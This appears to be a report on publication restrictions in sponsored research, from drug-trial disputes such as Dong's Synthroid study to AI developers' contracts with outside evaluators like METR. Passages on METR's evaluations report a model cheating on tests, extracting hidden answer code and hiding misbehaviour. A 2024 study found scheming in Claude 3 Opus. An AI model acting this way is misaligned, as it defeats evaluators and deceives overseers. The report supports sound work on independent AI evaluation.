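Even when the definitions are closer, a gap remains between the 7% of American schools that might accept a veto and the 31% of Danish trials in which investigators had to comply with comments. Differences between the two countries could explain part of the gap, and the type of document could explain another part. The sponsor usually writes one protocol for every hospital in a trial, while each hospital signs its own contract and may negotiate better terms there. An American medical school could truthfully say that it refuses vetoes and still take part in a trial whose protocol contains one. The contract's wording would determine whether it overrides the protocol, but a researcher who has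 read only the protocol may believe that publishing requires the company's permission.

Administrators can also be wrong about their own institutions. A contracts office that signs more than 100 trial agreements a year may overlook a broad definition of confidential information in some of them, and the official who answers the survey would not know. The official would not know about private consulting contracts either. Mello and colleagues found that only 36% of medical and public health schools required faculty to submit at least some of these contracts for review. Two American companies told Kneller and colleagues that they hired professors as consultants instead of sponsoring research through the university. One did so partly to avoid tension over publication, and the other did so to own the inventions. None of the contract reviews covers these arrangements.

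The type of sponsor probably also matters. A drug company needs data from late trials to get a drug approved and sell it, so an unfavourable paper can be very expensive. Kneller and colleagues found that companies seldom argued about publication in exploratory research, where neither side knew what would come of it, but often did when the project was close to a product. The rate of violations in clinical trials is therefore probably too high an estimate for university research in general. It may be a better guide to research that tests a company's existing product, which includes most outside studies of AI models.

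No study described here has followed a representative sample of contracts from the sponsor's first draft to the published paper. Such a study would show how often companies ask for a veto, how often universities accept it and how often companies then use it. It would also need to cover papers that were never written, because a professor who knows that the company can refuse permission may drop an unwelcome finding before drafting anything, and the company would never have to use its veto.

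Universities already hold much of the information. Their contracts offices keep sponsors' drafts and the signed agreements, and receive some of the objections sponsors raise during review. A university could publish yearly counts of the vetoes sponsors requested, the vetoes it accepted and the papers sponsors delayed, without naming any company.

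## What happens when a publication clause is disputed

A sponsor that objects to a paper can often delay it without going to court. In three well-known disputes between drug companies and medical researchers, the findings eventually appeared before any court had ruled on the publication clause. The timing depended heavily on whether someone was willing to defend the researchers if the company sued.

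### Dong and Boots

In 1987, Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco to compare the drug with three rival products. Dong signed the contract in May 1988. Its confidentiality clause, quoted in the JAMA editorial *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), prohibited her from publishing or releasing the study's data "without written consent" from Flint.

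The clause broke university policy, which allowed a sponsor at most 30 days for comments and another 60 for a patent application. But the university did not generally require central review of such contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the wording was routine.

By the end of 1990, her team had found all four products equivalent. This was bad news for Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, because Synthroid dominated a $600 million annual market partly on the claim that its rivals were not equivalent. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems with it, and a university lawyer told Dong that the clause was unlikely to matter. JAMA accepted her paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995.

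Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. A new university lawyer had decided that the contract overrode Dong's general right to publish, and the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

The clause restrained only the researchers. Later in 1995, company employees published their own analysis of the UCSF data, without acknowledging the people who had collected them, and reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's paper appeared in April 1997, about 27 months late. By then, the Wall Street Journal had exposed the dispute, and the US Food and Drug Administration had sent a letter accusing Knoll, the drug's new owner, of misbranding Synthroid. Less than three weeks after that letter, Knoll agreed not to block the paper.

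The university could have asked a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the contract meant before anyone broke it. According to Rennie, nobody pursued this because the researchers expected a long court battle and feared that the university would abandon them if the company sued after publication. He thinks Boots would probably not have sued a university that backed its staff. That is plausible, but the clause was clear and Dong had signed it. The university could have argued that she had no authority to bind it, which would have protected its money but not hers.

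### Kahn and Immune Response

UCSF acted differently five years later. In September 1995, the company Immune Response had made agreements with UCSF and Harvard for a trial of Remune, a treatment meant to strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV. James Kahn of UCSF led the trial, which enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 medical centres. The trial ended early, in May 1999, after independent monitors found no sign of benefit.

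UCSF (2000) said the agreements gave the university the right to publish. But according to CBS News, the company said Kahn needed its approval and had broken a confidentiality agreement.

The first dispute was over data. UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) reports that the company announced in January 2000 that its own consultant would analyse the final dataset, although the trial's protocol gave that job to the researchers. When they objected, the company offered them the data in exchange for a veto over publications. If this account is accurate, the offer supports the university's reading of the agreements, because the company would not have needed to bargain for a veto it already had.

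The researchers refused and wrote the paper from interim data, which they estimated contained 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression. They sent the manuscript to the company on 4 July 2000, received comments on 8 August and made some of the changes it wanted. On 1 September, the company began arbitration to block publication and demanded $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university. The university filed a counterclaim asserting its right to publish and seeking the missing data.

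JAMA published the paper on 1 November, 120 days after the company received the manuscript. The National Academies' model clause allows the same delay for a patent request, so the threat hardly slowed publication.

BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* reports that the company also argued the paper should have waited until all the trial's investigators had reviewed and agreed on it. Such a rule could have let any of the 77 centres delay the paper. Kahn's team could not consult all the investigators anyway because, according to UCSF, the company refused to supply their addresses.

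Immune Response withdrew its demand for money in September 2001, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). The withdrawal did not settle who was right about the wording. The law firm Wiggin and Dana had written in *Disputes with Investigators Over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* that the company failed to stop the paper "despite an agreement to the contrary".

### Olivieri and Apotex

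Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the University of Toronto and its affiliated Hospital for Sick Children, signed three agreements with the drug company Apotex about deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. The agreements had different publication terms. *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned, reproduces them.

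| Agreement | Signed | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trial comparing deferiprone with the standard drug | April 1993 | Results secret during the contract and for one year afterwards; no publication without Apotex's written approval |
| Consulting on a safety trial abroad | June 1995 | Results secret during the contract and for three years afterwards; Apotex's consent required, but not to be unreasonably withheld |
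| Long-term trial | October 1995 | No confidentiality clause; the protocol let Apotex review papers but not stop them |

In early 1996, data from the long-term trial suggested that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. The chair of the hospital's ethics board directed Olivieri to inform the patients. On 24 May, Apotex ended both Toronto trials and warned her that it would take legal action if she disclosed the risk. More warnings followed, about one a month for a year.

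Apotex based its threats mainly on the 1993 contract, which covered a different trial. The long-term trial's contract stated that it replaced any earlier agreement about that trial's patients. The committee therefore concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for suppressing the finding.

Several people who could have noticed this did not. Olivieri's lawyers never used the argument, and the committee could not find out why. In 1997, the hospital's law firm advised that the 1993 clause was probably enforceable "on its face", apparently without seeing the later contract. A review that the hospital commissioned in 1998 assumed that the 1993 contract covered both trials.

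The 1993 clause did cover the comparison trial, and Olivieri wanted to publish those results too. Daniel Soberman, a contract law professor who advised the committee, considered the clause void insofar as it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a material risk. His reasoning protects warnings to patients more clearly than it protects conference talks. Her lawyers defended the talks by arguing that the public interest in the data overrode any duty of secrecy.

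Neither the university nor the hospital had approved the 1993 contract, but CAUT thinks either would have, because the one-year ban complied with the university's 1975 publication policy. The medical dean asked Apotex to stop its threats, without success. The hospital told Olivieri's lawyer that it did not want to get involved in the contractual question. Neither institution gave her effective support until January 1999.

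The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, agreed to defend her, and she then presented the first findings at a conference in December 1996. Two months later, she identified a second risk, liver damage. Apotex warned her again, and on her lawyers' advice she withdrew two conference abstracts and took her name off a third. She presented the liver finding in April 1997, and the New England Journal of Medicine published her full article in August 1998.

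CAUT had taken Olivieri's side before the inquiry reported, so the inquiry's judgements about people's conduct call for some caution. The contracts and the warnings are better evidence. Apotex later denied threatening her, but the committee quotes a voicemail in which a company vice-president told her she would "be subject to legal action" if she gave patients her assessment of the drug.

### Kypri and a government funder

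Government agencies can ask for the same power. In 2012, Kypros Kypri, an Australian public health researcher, won a grant of less than $50,000 from a state agency to test a programme for identifying and advising hospital patients with drinking problems. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) describes the negotiation that followed.

The draft contract barred the university from publishing "any articles, statements or any other information" without the agency's prior written approval. It also gave the agency all the intellectual property and let it end the project at any time without giving a reason.

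Kypri replied that the publication clause conflicted with the university's statutory duty to promote free enquiry. He offered to send the agency a copy of anything the team intended to publish, at least 28 days before publication. He rejected the termination clause. He also proposed that the university own the intellectual property and license it to the agency, or that the two share it.

The agency told Kypri that its approval was required and that he could "relinquish the grant" if he disagreed. It added that this was its standard contract and that nobody had complained before. The university's legal office called the draft "a nice clear contract" and offered to seek changes if he wanted them. Kypri concluded that the university would have signed if his team had not objected.

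After several months of emails and phone calls, the agency accepted the 28-day notice and joint ownership, and deleted the termination clause, which it said somebody had left in from another contract by mistake. It also stressed that the changes set no precedent, so the next applicant might receive the original draft. The final publication clause was better for the researchers than most university templates, because it gave the agency time to read a paper but no right to object to it.

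### Who can sue whom

Usually, only the parties to a contract can sue each other for breaking it, so if the university signs, the sponsor would normally sue the university. Dong and Olivieri were more exposed to lawsuits because they had signed on their own behalf.

A sponsor may make a claim against the researcher personally even when its agreement is with the university. *AIDS Team Publishes Article Despite Lawsuit* (Kofol, 2000) reports that Immune Response made its claim against both Kahn and the university's governing board. A professor named in a claim has to answer it even if it is weak, and needs to know who will pay the lawyer.

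UCSF's treatment of Dong shows why a general promise to defend staff may not be enough. The university held that it would no longer have to defend the researchers if they published against its advice. Rennie argued that California law required the university to defend its employees. A researcher in this position would have to resolve that disagreement with the university while also facing the company.

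A sponsor can seek an order to stop publication, or damages afterwards. The damages claimed may be based on lost sales rather than the size of the grant, so a small study of a profitable product can lead to a very large claim. Researchers and universities can also seek a declaratory judgment, which UCSF failed to seek for Dong, or an order for the sponsor to hand over data, which it sought for Kahn.

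Some claims do not depend on a publication clause. In 2000, Olivieri sued Apotex for libel over its chairman's remarks on television. Apotex counterclaimed for $10 million, alleging that she had made false statements about the drug. One of those statements repeated findings from her article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Apotex also relied on the 1993 contract, although its ban on publication had expired three years earlier. In November 2008, an Ontario judge ordered Apotex to carry out a settlement that included paying Olivieri $800,000, and the company appealed, according to CAUT's *Apotex Inc. a corporation above the courts*.

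### Why a threat can be enough

Suppose the battery company threatens to sue for $7 million over the paper on its additive, and the university's lawyer puts the chance of losing at 5%. The expected loss is $350,000, before legal fees. The paper earns the university no money, so a cautious lawyer may recommend waiting even if the contract clearly allows publication.

The sponsor may profit from every month of delay. Dong's team estimated that patients and insurers could save $356 million a year by replacing Synthroid with the cheaper products. At that rate, they could have saved about $800 million in the 27 months between the planned and actual publication dates. The real figure would be lower, because not every patient would have switched, but the sum is large enough that a company in that position could gain from a dispute it expected to lose. BASF, the German chemical group, bought Boots's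 drug business for $1.4 billion two months after Dong withdrew the paper.

Good legal advice can also slow publication. Olivieri's lawyers recommended that she tell Apotex about each planned disclosure and wait for its answer before telling anyone else. This reduced her risk, and Apotex did not sue her while those lawyers represented her. But it also let Apotex delay a disclosure by sending a letter. When she found signs of liver damage, she told her patients on the same day she told the company, without informing her lawyers first.

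A clause that meets the academic baseline makes a sponsor's threats less credible, but it can't prevent them. Researchers would be safer if the university also promised in writing, before the project began, to defend them if they published as the contract allows.

### Control of data and money

None of the five tests in the academic baseline requires a sponsor to hand over data, so a contract could pass them all and still leave the researchers with nothing to publish. Kahn's team had data to publish only because the trial's monitors had already received most of it.

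Control of the data can also help researchers. Gary Brittenham, an American colleague of Olivieri's, measured iron levels for the Toronto trials in his own laboratory and had no contract with Apotex for that work. The company tried to persuade him not to present the liver findings at a conference in Bruges, but it had no contractual basis for threatening him. He refused, and would give Apotex his audited source data only on his own terms.

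Apotex used its right to end the trials early just after Olivieri prepared to tell patients about the first risk. The Australian agency's termination clause would have let it do the same, so Kypri had good reason to oppose that clause as well as the veto.

A sponsor's money can discourage people who never signed the contract from helping researchers publish. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated sending the company a letter asking it to let Dong publish. Members narrowly voted against sending it. One of Dong's co-authors belonged to the association but missed the debate, partly because the contract barred him from discussing the study.

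While Apotex was threatening Olivieri, the University of Toronto was negotiating with the company for what would have been the largest donation the university had ever received. The talks gave the university a reason to avoid a confrontation, but this does not prove that they made it less willing to help her. Kypri had more freedom to refuse his funder's terms because the grant was small and did not pay anyone already on his staff.

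## What AI developers' access terms say about publication

Whether an outside researcher needs permission to publish a study of an AI model depends mainly on whether the model is publicly available. A researcher who tests a released model accepts the same terms as any customer and can usually publish freely. One who tests a model before release may need the developer's written approval, as Betty Dong needed Flint's for her thyroid study.

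OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published parts of its contracts for pre-release testing. For Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, most of the evidence comes from their answers to a survey. The table lists the kinds of access from most open to most restricted.

| Kind of access | What the researcher signs | Who can stop a paper |
|---|---|---|
| A released model | The developer's ordinary online terms | Nobody under OpenAI's publication policy, though a developer can close the account |
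| Research credits from OpenAI | The same terms, after a successful application | Nobody under the same policy |
| Early access to OpenAI's models | Short additional terms from December 2024 | Nobody under the additional terms, but OpenAI can end the access |
| Testing before release | A non-disclosure agreement or supplier contract | OpenAI, under its published excerpts; other developers have disclosed less |
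| Work as a contractor | A consulting contract | Anthropic, under a contract from 2024 |

### Released models and research credits

Much outside research uses a released model through its API, which lets a researcher's software send questions to the model and collect the answers. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API and does not ask authors to send a draft or wait for permission. It asks them to report any safety or security problem immediately through its disclosure programme, but sets no period for which they must delay publication.

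The policy is less clear about papers on security or misuse, where OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". That could mean repairing a flaw or restricting the authors' account. OpenAI also tells people who post the model's answers on social media not to share anything that may offend others, and makes no express exception for research. This could affect a paper on racist answers, which has to quote some of them. OpenAI would find it hard to object to such a paper because it invites work on bias in the same policy, but the wording could still worry a cautious author. The policy is undated but old, since its sample acknowledgement still names GPT-3, a model from 2020.

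A developer can still cut a study short by closing the researcher's account. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that developers may suspend or terminate the accounts of people who test models for weaknesses, and that few have an adequate appeals process. Researchers can't easily avoid this risk, because testing whether a model helps with fraud requires asking it for that help. A suspension does not stop anyone from publishing data already collected, but it may leave too little for a paper. The study's interviews date from spring 2024, and some developers may have improved their appeals processes since.

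Developers lose even this power if they release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because researchers can then run their own copy. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, tested two such models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in early 2025. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both tests as having no company involvement. METR had no agreement with DeepSeek that could have delayed its findings.

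OpenAI also gives some researchers API credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, people at universities, other research organisations and non-profits can apply for up to $1,000 to spend within 12 months on any publicly available model. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. It refers applicants to the publication policy, so recipients seem to have the same freedom to publish as paying customers.

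The company does choose which projects to support. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that such control lets developers favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. The effect is probably small when the support is worth $1,000, because a rejected applicant can pay for the API instead. It would be larger if the developer were offering access to a model that nobody could buy.

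### Early access

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limit the access to safety research and forbid researchers to share it or to train other models on the answers. They contain no publication clause, so they give OpenAI no right to approve publications. But they supplement the company's Business Terms, its general contract for API customers, so a researcher would also have to check whether those terms make the behaviour of an unreleased model confidential.

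The terms do let OpenAI interrupt the research. It may read the researchers' questions and the model's answers to enforce its rules, and may withdraw any feature without notice. Suppose a university medical group gets early access and sees signs that the model gives worse advice to patients who write poor English. The additional terms don't require the group to show OpenAI its paper, but OpenAI could see the pattern in the group's questions and end the access before the group had tested enough cases to be sure.

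Researchers do not have to give OpenAI feedback, but if they do, the company can use it without restriction. If the medical group reports the problem early, OpenAI might fix it before the paper appears. Patients would benefit, and the paper would still correctly describe the version the group tested.

### OpenAI's contracts for testing before release

Developers also ask particular organisations to test a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work: independent tests, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which specialists use the model on tasks from their field. Outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. In return, some get early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the chain of thought (the text a model produces while reasoning towards an answer).

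An appendix reproduces three excerpts from the company's agreements. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so other evaluators may have signed different wording.

The first excerpt lets an evaluator use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions: the use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. The third condition allows OpenAI to block publication, and the excerpts don't limit the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for the review or let the evaluator publish if OpenAI fails to reply. The unpublished parts of the contracts could contain such limits, but OpenAI mentions none in its explanation.

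OpenAI's definition of confidential information also includes the evaluator's own findings. In the first excerpt, it covers unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them.

The second excerpt is broader still, making all of the evaluator's work product confidential, whether or not the model is public, along with the terms of the agreement. If the two excerpts come from the same contract, the right to publish in one depends entirely on OpenAI's permission under the other. An evaluator that believed OpenAI was misusing its approval right might also be unable to show anyone the clause. OpenAI has reduced that problem by publishing the excerpts, but an evaluator still could not freely reveal how its own contract differed.

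The condition about commercial use could cause trouble for firms that are paid to test AI models. A published report shows potential clients what the firm can do, and the excerpt does not define the boundary between research and advertising.

### What changes once the model is public

Under the first excerpt, a model counts as unreleased if the general public does not have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. Some results therefore stop being secret if the evaluator waits until the model is released. But the definition treats each version and snapshot separately, and developers often give evaluators an early version before the final one.

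Suppose the medical group becomes an outside evaluator. It tests an early version on 1 March and the final version on 15 March, and OpenAI releases the final version on 1 April. If the group proposes to publish on 10 April, its 15 March results are from a released model. Its 1 March results are still from an unreleased one, and they would remain confidential for years if OpenAI never released that version. Comparing the two sets of results might show that a late change to the model had harmed some patients, but the group would need permission to publish the comparison.

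The group would need OpenAI's written approval even for the results from 15 March, because the third condition in the first excerpt has no exception for released models. OpenAI would, however, have one less reason to refuse approval once the model was released.

The third excerpt gives researchers more freedom. It refers to a "Researcher" rather than a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different type of agreement. It exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality to the extent that the results come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Other results need approval. Most information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI could argue that the abilities of an unreleased model are a trade secret, so the two-year limit might not apply to the most important findings.

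OpenAI describes its rule somewhat differently in a survey answer printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It says evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but results from before release need approval. Under that version, the medical group would need approval to publish the results of its tests from 15 March, although the third excerpt seems to exempt those tests because they concern the version now on sale.

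The group could avoid the question by repeating its tests on medical questions as an ordinary customer after 1 April. But it could not repeat tests on a version without safeguards, or reproduce findings that depend on reading the full chain of thought, if the public never gets access to either. Evaluators ask for this deeper access because it can reveal things that ordinary tests miss, so the results they cannot reproduce later may be the most informative.

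### OpenAI's reasons for approval

OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. It argues that evaluators sometimes need non-public information to do their work, and says it wants them to publish what they learn about safety without revealing its intellectual property. As evidence that they can, it lists three reports published after its review: one by METR and one by the security firm Irregular, both on GPT-5, and one on the earlier model o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

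Confidentiality is a good reason for OpenAI to see a draft. A company that could not check drafts for secrets would probably tell evaluators less, and the public would get shallower reports. This supports a right to remove secrets, and some AI agreements give the company only that right, as the next section describes. It does not explain why OpenAI needs to approve the parts that contain no secrets.

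Accuracy is a weaker reason for giving a company power over publication, because the company can point out mistakes without it. Sponsors of university research normally have only a right to comment for this purpose. It can also be hard to separate a factual error from an unwelcome interpretation. For example, the evaluator's main question may be whether a model misunderstood a rule or deliberately broke it.

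Money could affect evaluators as well. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the offer. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and free usage. Even unpaid evaluators will usually want access to the next model.

### How approval has worked for METR

METR has published the most useful account of how OpenAI uses its approval right. OpenAI reviewed four of METR's reports, dated from August 2025 to June 2026. METR published all four and says that none of the reviews changed its conclusions.

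The first concerned GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what it had redacted: details and wording from a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. These deletions are consistent with a confidentiality review, but they also made the report harder to check, because readers could see less of the reasoning on which METR had based its judgement.

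OpenAI asked for a change to a report on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. The company had tested whether criminals could retrain the model to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and METR reviewed its methods. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

One recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR's discussion of the company's response originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because the company considers drafts confidential. METR did so, disclosed the edit in a footnote and described it as the one material change to the content.

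The request was legitimate because OpenAI had supplied the draft in confidence. But the deleted passage concerned a point on which METR was criticising the company. METR kept the criticism and reported that OpenAI had still not published its criteria. Readers lost evidence about how the company's account had changed, and they cannot judge how much that mattered. Even a review limited to confidential information can therefore weaken the support for an unwelcome finding.

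In November 2025, METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software. METR received an early version on 4 November and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It published the final report that month, so the review took at most 16 days, about half the time the Ohio template allows a university's sponsor.

According to a footnote, METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the staff would check for confidential information and intellectual property and would not judge the conclusions about safety. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation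 as robust formal oversight.

The understanding is narrower than the review OpenAI describes, which also covers factual accuracy. METR's freedom to publish results from public access is closer to the third contract excerpt than to the first. This may be because METR, which takes no payment for this work, signs as a researcher rather than a supplier, but neither side has published the full agreement.

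The Codex-Max report also relied partly on information METR could not publish. METR estimated that, within six months, OpenAI's models would still be unable to complete half of a set of software tasks that took a skilled person 20 hours or more. It thought this limit was justified partly because of something OpenAI had told it in confidence, which the report mentioned but did not reveal.

The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of the informal understanding because its findings were less flattering. According to METR, the model cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. It could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but if cheating counted as success, that estimate rose to more than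 270 hours, which is beyond what the tests can reliably measure. The report also describes the model's attempts to conceal misbehaviour, drawing partly on incidents inside OpenAI that the company had shared.

OpenAI approved all of this, so it does not use its approval right to remove everything embarrassing, but it could have blocked some of it. METR did not trust either figure and judged the model's abilities partly from other test scores that OpenAI had given it. If those scores were not public, OpenAI had a legal right to withhold the overall conclusion. It had the same right over METR's remarks about internal incidents, to the extent that they relied on non-public information.

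The four reports are good evidence about METR and weaker evidence about evaluators in general. METR is well known, takes no fee and would attract attention if it stopped publishing. A small firm that depends on OpenAI's payments is less able to object to an edit. Published reports also show only the cases that OpenAI approved, and the company has not disclosed how many reports it refused, delayed or changed.

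METR considers the arrangement reasonable at this stage because it lets both sides try out this kind of evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. The informal understanding has held so far, but it depends on the people who run the review. A new legal team could enforce the written contract instead, because the understanding is not legally binding.

### What other developers have disclosed

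The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. In a survey, it asks them who tested their most capable public model before release and how those testers could publish their findings. In July 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI responded, but Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

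Zhipu's answers were the most generous. It told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators could publish without approval after release, and that it had committed in advance to reproducing an independent report without redactions. No other company in either round shown below made the second commitment. But Zhipu also wrote that it intended to share its model with independent organisations and preferred not to name them, so outsiders could not ask those organisations whether the terms worked as Zhipu described.

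Five companies took part in the next round, as Cumming reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic confirmed that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name any testers there. It referred readers to its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and to a page on its voluntary commitments.

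The round published in July 2026 provides the fullest comparison.

| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval needed for results from before release; free publication of tests on the released model | The same, but some findings stay internal |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Free publication after release, or publication after review; a promise to reproduce a report unredacted | No outside testing before release |
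| Anthropic | No response | Publication after company review and possible redaction, or a company summary |
| Google DeepMind | No response | A company summary only |
| Meta | No response | Names its testers but gives no answer on publication |
| xAI | No outside testing before release | No response |

Anthropic's entry for 2026 relies on the order of the columns in the published survey, because the answer itself does not name the company. The answer also does not show whether Anthropic can refuse permission to publish or can only remove secrets. OpenAI chose the same option, publication after review and possible redaction, for work that needs its written approval, so the option covers both arrangements. Anthropic's testing contracts would show which one applies to its evaluators.

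Google DeepMind's answer gives outside testers the smallest role. The company says it publishes high-level summaries of their findings and has the final say over the content. Its testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro included Apollo Research and the security firm Dreadnode, and readers have only Google's account of what they found. This does not prove that Google forbids them to publish, since the question asked which arrangements had applied, and perhaps none of the testers wanted to publish.

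OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards contain, though it sends evaluators its summaries beforehand to confirm the facts. This is less of a problem than a right to approve the evaluator's own report, because a company can reasonably decide what goes into its own document. But it becomes a problem when the company's summary is the only account available.

Some findings stay unpublished because the evaluator prefers it. OpenAI cites some testing by government bodies in the United States and Britain as an example. A government that has found a way to make a model help with a weapon has reason to keep the method secret, whatever the developer wants.

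Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. The companies that answered chose from a list of options and added short comments. The survey had no questions about how long reviews took or whether a company had ever refused permission.

### Outsiders who sign as contractors

Some researchers need more access than a developer gives to outside evaluators. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, became a paid contractor at Anthropic so he could use its models as an employee would. He was studying whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme, that is, pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He later posted the confidentiality section of his contract, with Anthropic's permission.

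The section required him to keep information secret unless Anthropic authorised disclosure in writing "in each instance". It covered anything not generally known outside the company that he obtained, gained access to or created through his work. Its examples include research, technical data and laboratory notebooks. His own results were therefore confidential as soon as he produced them, and Anthropic could have stopped a paper by withholding permission. The duty had no end date and lasted until the information became widely known without anyone breaching confidentiality.

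This wording is ordinary for a consultant, who normally works for the client's benefit, but it is poorly suited to someone who joins a company to study its product independently. The section had no separate right to publish research and no period after which silence counted as permission. Its main exception, which comes from American trade secret law, let him report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but would not have covered a worrying result that did not suggest a crime.

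In practice, Anthropic let the project go ahead, and the results were published even though they showed scheming in the company's own model. Greenblatt said he had no duty to avoid criticising the company. He had asked for as little pay as possible and received no shares, which reduced his financial interest in pleasing Anthropic.

He saw the arrangement as a way for outsiders to do research that would otherwise require them to join the company. A lower-paid researcher who needs the same access for their next project still has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the contract permits criticism. The posted text is one contract from 2024, and Anthropic may have given later contractors different terms.

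## AI agreements that allow redaction but not a veto

In 2026, some AI developers showed METR their unreleased models and internal records without keeping a right to block its reports. METR wrote the conclusions, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear. An evaluator working on these terms does not need the written approval that OpenAI's published contracts require. But readers may be unable to check the evaluator's conclusions, because the company can remove the supporting evidence.

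### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

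METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report, published in May 2026. No company had a right to approve that report. The companies cleared the facts before they saw the public text, which made it harder for them to withhold a fact because they disliked the claim it supported. They could still do so, since the private reports probably gave each company a good idea of what METR thought.

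One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for their approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A week is much shorter than the review period in most university contracts, but the companies had already addressed confidentiality by then.

The most serious weakness METR lists is that a company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, read a harsh private report and left, readers would have seen the same report on the same four companies. If companies with worse safety practices are more likely to leave, a report on those that stay makes the industry look safer than it is. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and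 some might not have joined without it.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. The report opens with a redaction statement, a declaration that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. That is useful to readers who want to know what METR concluded, but an insurer interested in one company's security might have found the missing details more important than METR did.

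Other omissions were METR's own choice. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Any careful editor would do the same, but METR connects these cuts to its need for good relations with the companies. If it was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report would be too favorable even if every sentence in it was true. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might have wanted.

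METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot a clear improvement on agreements that required company approval. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

### Old and new terms at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the team will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic had recently signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

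Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

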